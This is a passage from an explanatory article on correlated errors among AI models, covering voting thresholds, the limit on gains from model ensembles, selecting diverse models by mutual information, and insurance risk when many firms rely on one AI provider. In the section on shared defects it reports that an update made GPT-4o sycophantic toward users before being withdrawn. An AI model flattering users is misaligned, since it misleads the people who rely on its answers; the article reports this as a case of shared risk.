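| 4 | 13.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 27.1% | 0.3% |

If one item in 100 has a fault and a missed fault costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, requiring two flags is cheapest. Requiring a simple majority would cost about a third more. The best threshold depends on these costs and on how common faults are.

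When one flag is enough, correlation between the models increases misses and reduces false alarms. These models miss 0.8% of faults and raise false alarms on 14.4% of sound items, whereas independent models would miss 0.001% and raise false alarms on 22.6%. An analyst therefore needs to measure joint failures separately on faulty and sound items. Adding a sixth model under the same rule would lower misses and raise false alarms.

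### The most that combining can gain

Before paying for several models, an operator can calculate the largest possible benefit. Since a system that always outputs one of its members' answers can't be right on more than a share 1 − A of inputs, its gain over the best single model is, as Chen shows, at most

P(best model wrong) − A

Chen turns this into a guarantee by replacing A with its lower Clopper-Pearson limit. If the resulting gain is smaller than the cost of running the extra models, the operator can decide against them without building anything.

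For Kohli's nine judges, the lower 95% limit for A is 4.0%, so no such system could be right more than 96.0% of the time. That ceiling is about 24 percentage points above the best judge's accuracy of 71.8%, but majority voting gained only 0.2 points. A high ceiling means only that at least one judge was usually right, and a system would still have to identify which one to reach it.

Identifying that model is difficult. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found in June that a perfect choice among 15 models would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. A trained router, a program that picks a model for each question, achieved 9% of that gain, and even this could have been chance. Two more elaborate routers did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, asked to choose after reading a summary of each model's strengths, picked the best overall model every time. (These results predate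 the September audit.)

Faulty answer keys can make the guarantee wrong. The June count on MATH-500 put the ceiling at 97.0%, but after the audit a single model answered 98.8% of the questions correctly.

The ceiling also doesn't apply to systems that build a new answer from parts, such as the chemical-hazard vote. If each of three models leaves out a different statement, all three are wrong, but the vote restores the full list.

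### Choosing which models to combine

Turkmen and colleagues prove that the most accurate models make the best group if their errors are independent, but this is not necessarily true if their errors are correlated. They choose members by mutual information, which measures how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the right one. Their procedure starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new information.

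On the medical exam questions, choosing the most accurate models gave four from OpenAI in a row, with latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. The mutual-information procedure chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1 first, then Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Latent correlations between models from different families were only about 0.4 to 0.5. With five models, the mutual-information procedure had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A third method, which penalised all overlap between answers, added a model with 66% accuracy in its second step, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

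GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9%, so the five most accurate models together were no better than the best one. Even the better-chosen group reduced errors by only about one in 30. On general exam questions, four models chosen by mutual information had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with about 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone. These gains may be too small to justify making four or five times as many calls.

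This procedure suits a system that combines its models' answers. If the system needs only one model to work, the group with the lowest all-fail rate is the better choice. In either case, the chosen group needs a second test on new questions, because twelve models form 792 groups of five, and the group that looks best on one test has probably been lucky.

### One defect, many users

When separate firms use the same model, they can suffer losses at the same time without sending it the same input. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update about a week later because many users found it sycophantic. The update affected people asking about entirely different things. For this kind of risk, the useful error indicator records whether a firm suffers a loss in a given period, not whether a model fails on a given input. Correlations between errors on a shared test, such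 as those Li, Sarna and Lin measured, do not provide this indicator.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. In the first column below, claims are independent. In the second, all the firms rely on one AI provider, which has a 0.5% chance each year of a defect that causes claims at 80% of its customers. In the third, the firms are split evenly among four such providers, whose defects are independent.

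| | No shared defect | One provider | Four providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a defect in a year | | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Claims in a year with a defect | | about 800 | about 205 |
| Claims exceeded in at most 1% of years | 18 | 13 | about 205 |
| Average claims in the worst 1% of years | 19 | about 410 | about 210 |

Insurers call the figure in the fourth row the 99% value at risk. It is lowest for the most dangerous portfolio, because a defect with a 0.5% chance lies beyond the 1% cutoff. The last row, the tail value at risk, includes the defect and shows that spreading firms over four providers makes a bad year more common but halves the average loss in the worst years. The benefit would disappear if all four providers shared the same flaw.

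Cloud computing raises a similar problem. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) points out that if insurers could ignore the failure of a whole provider, it would be enough for them to minimise the variance of ordinary losses for a given average loss. A portfolio chosen that way can be too exposed to one provider.

### What insurers know about accumulated losses

The figures for the provider's defect in this example are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. Gomes (2026) notes in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* that there are no historical losses from AI catastrophes for estimating tail dependence. The only option is to borrow figures from similar events, such as cloud outages, compromised software suppliers or faulty model releases. Using an annual defect chance of 0.2% instead of 0.5% would cut the average for the worst 1% of years from about 410 claims to about 170.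 Even ten years without a defect would show only that its annual chance is below 26%, with 95% confidence.

Insurers also lack data on how their customers use AI. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, explains that an outside scan can detect that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. The use matters because a shared defect might cost one customer nothing but stop another's business.

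Researchers agree that dependence on a few providers could cause losses at many firms at once, but they disagree about how serious the risk is now. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no public product that covers accumulated losses across many insured firms. They think customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also warns in a white paper that such losses could spread quickly across industries and are hard to model with existing methods.

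Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also take the danger seriously, since three providers account for over 80% of deployments. But they consider it contained for now, because insurers exclude large provider outages and limit policies to tens of millions of dollars. They add that each provider runs several kinds of model with different weaknesses, and that most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps in an outage, which everyone notices, but much less when a model keeps running and gives wrong answers. Exclusions protect insurers by leaving the losses with the firms that use the models, but they don't reduce the total loss.

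Underwriters seemed less concerned when the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed them in mid-2025. They rated business interruption from an AI malfunction as plausible, but expected minor losses. They called customers' management of AI risks inadequate in only 18% of all responses. Trout and colleagues think underwriters are too optimistic, because only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

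The Lloyd's survey is weak evidence about accumulation because it asked about the size of individual losses, not about many customers claiming at once, and no scenario in its summary drew more than 19 responses. Leung and colleagues suggest a better test. If a major provider failed and caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market, the problem would be smaller than they fear.
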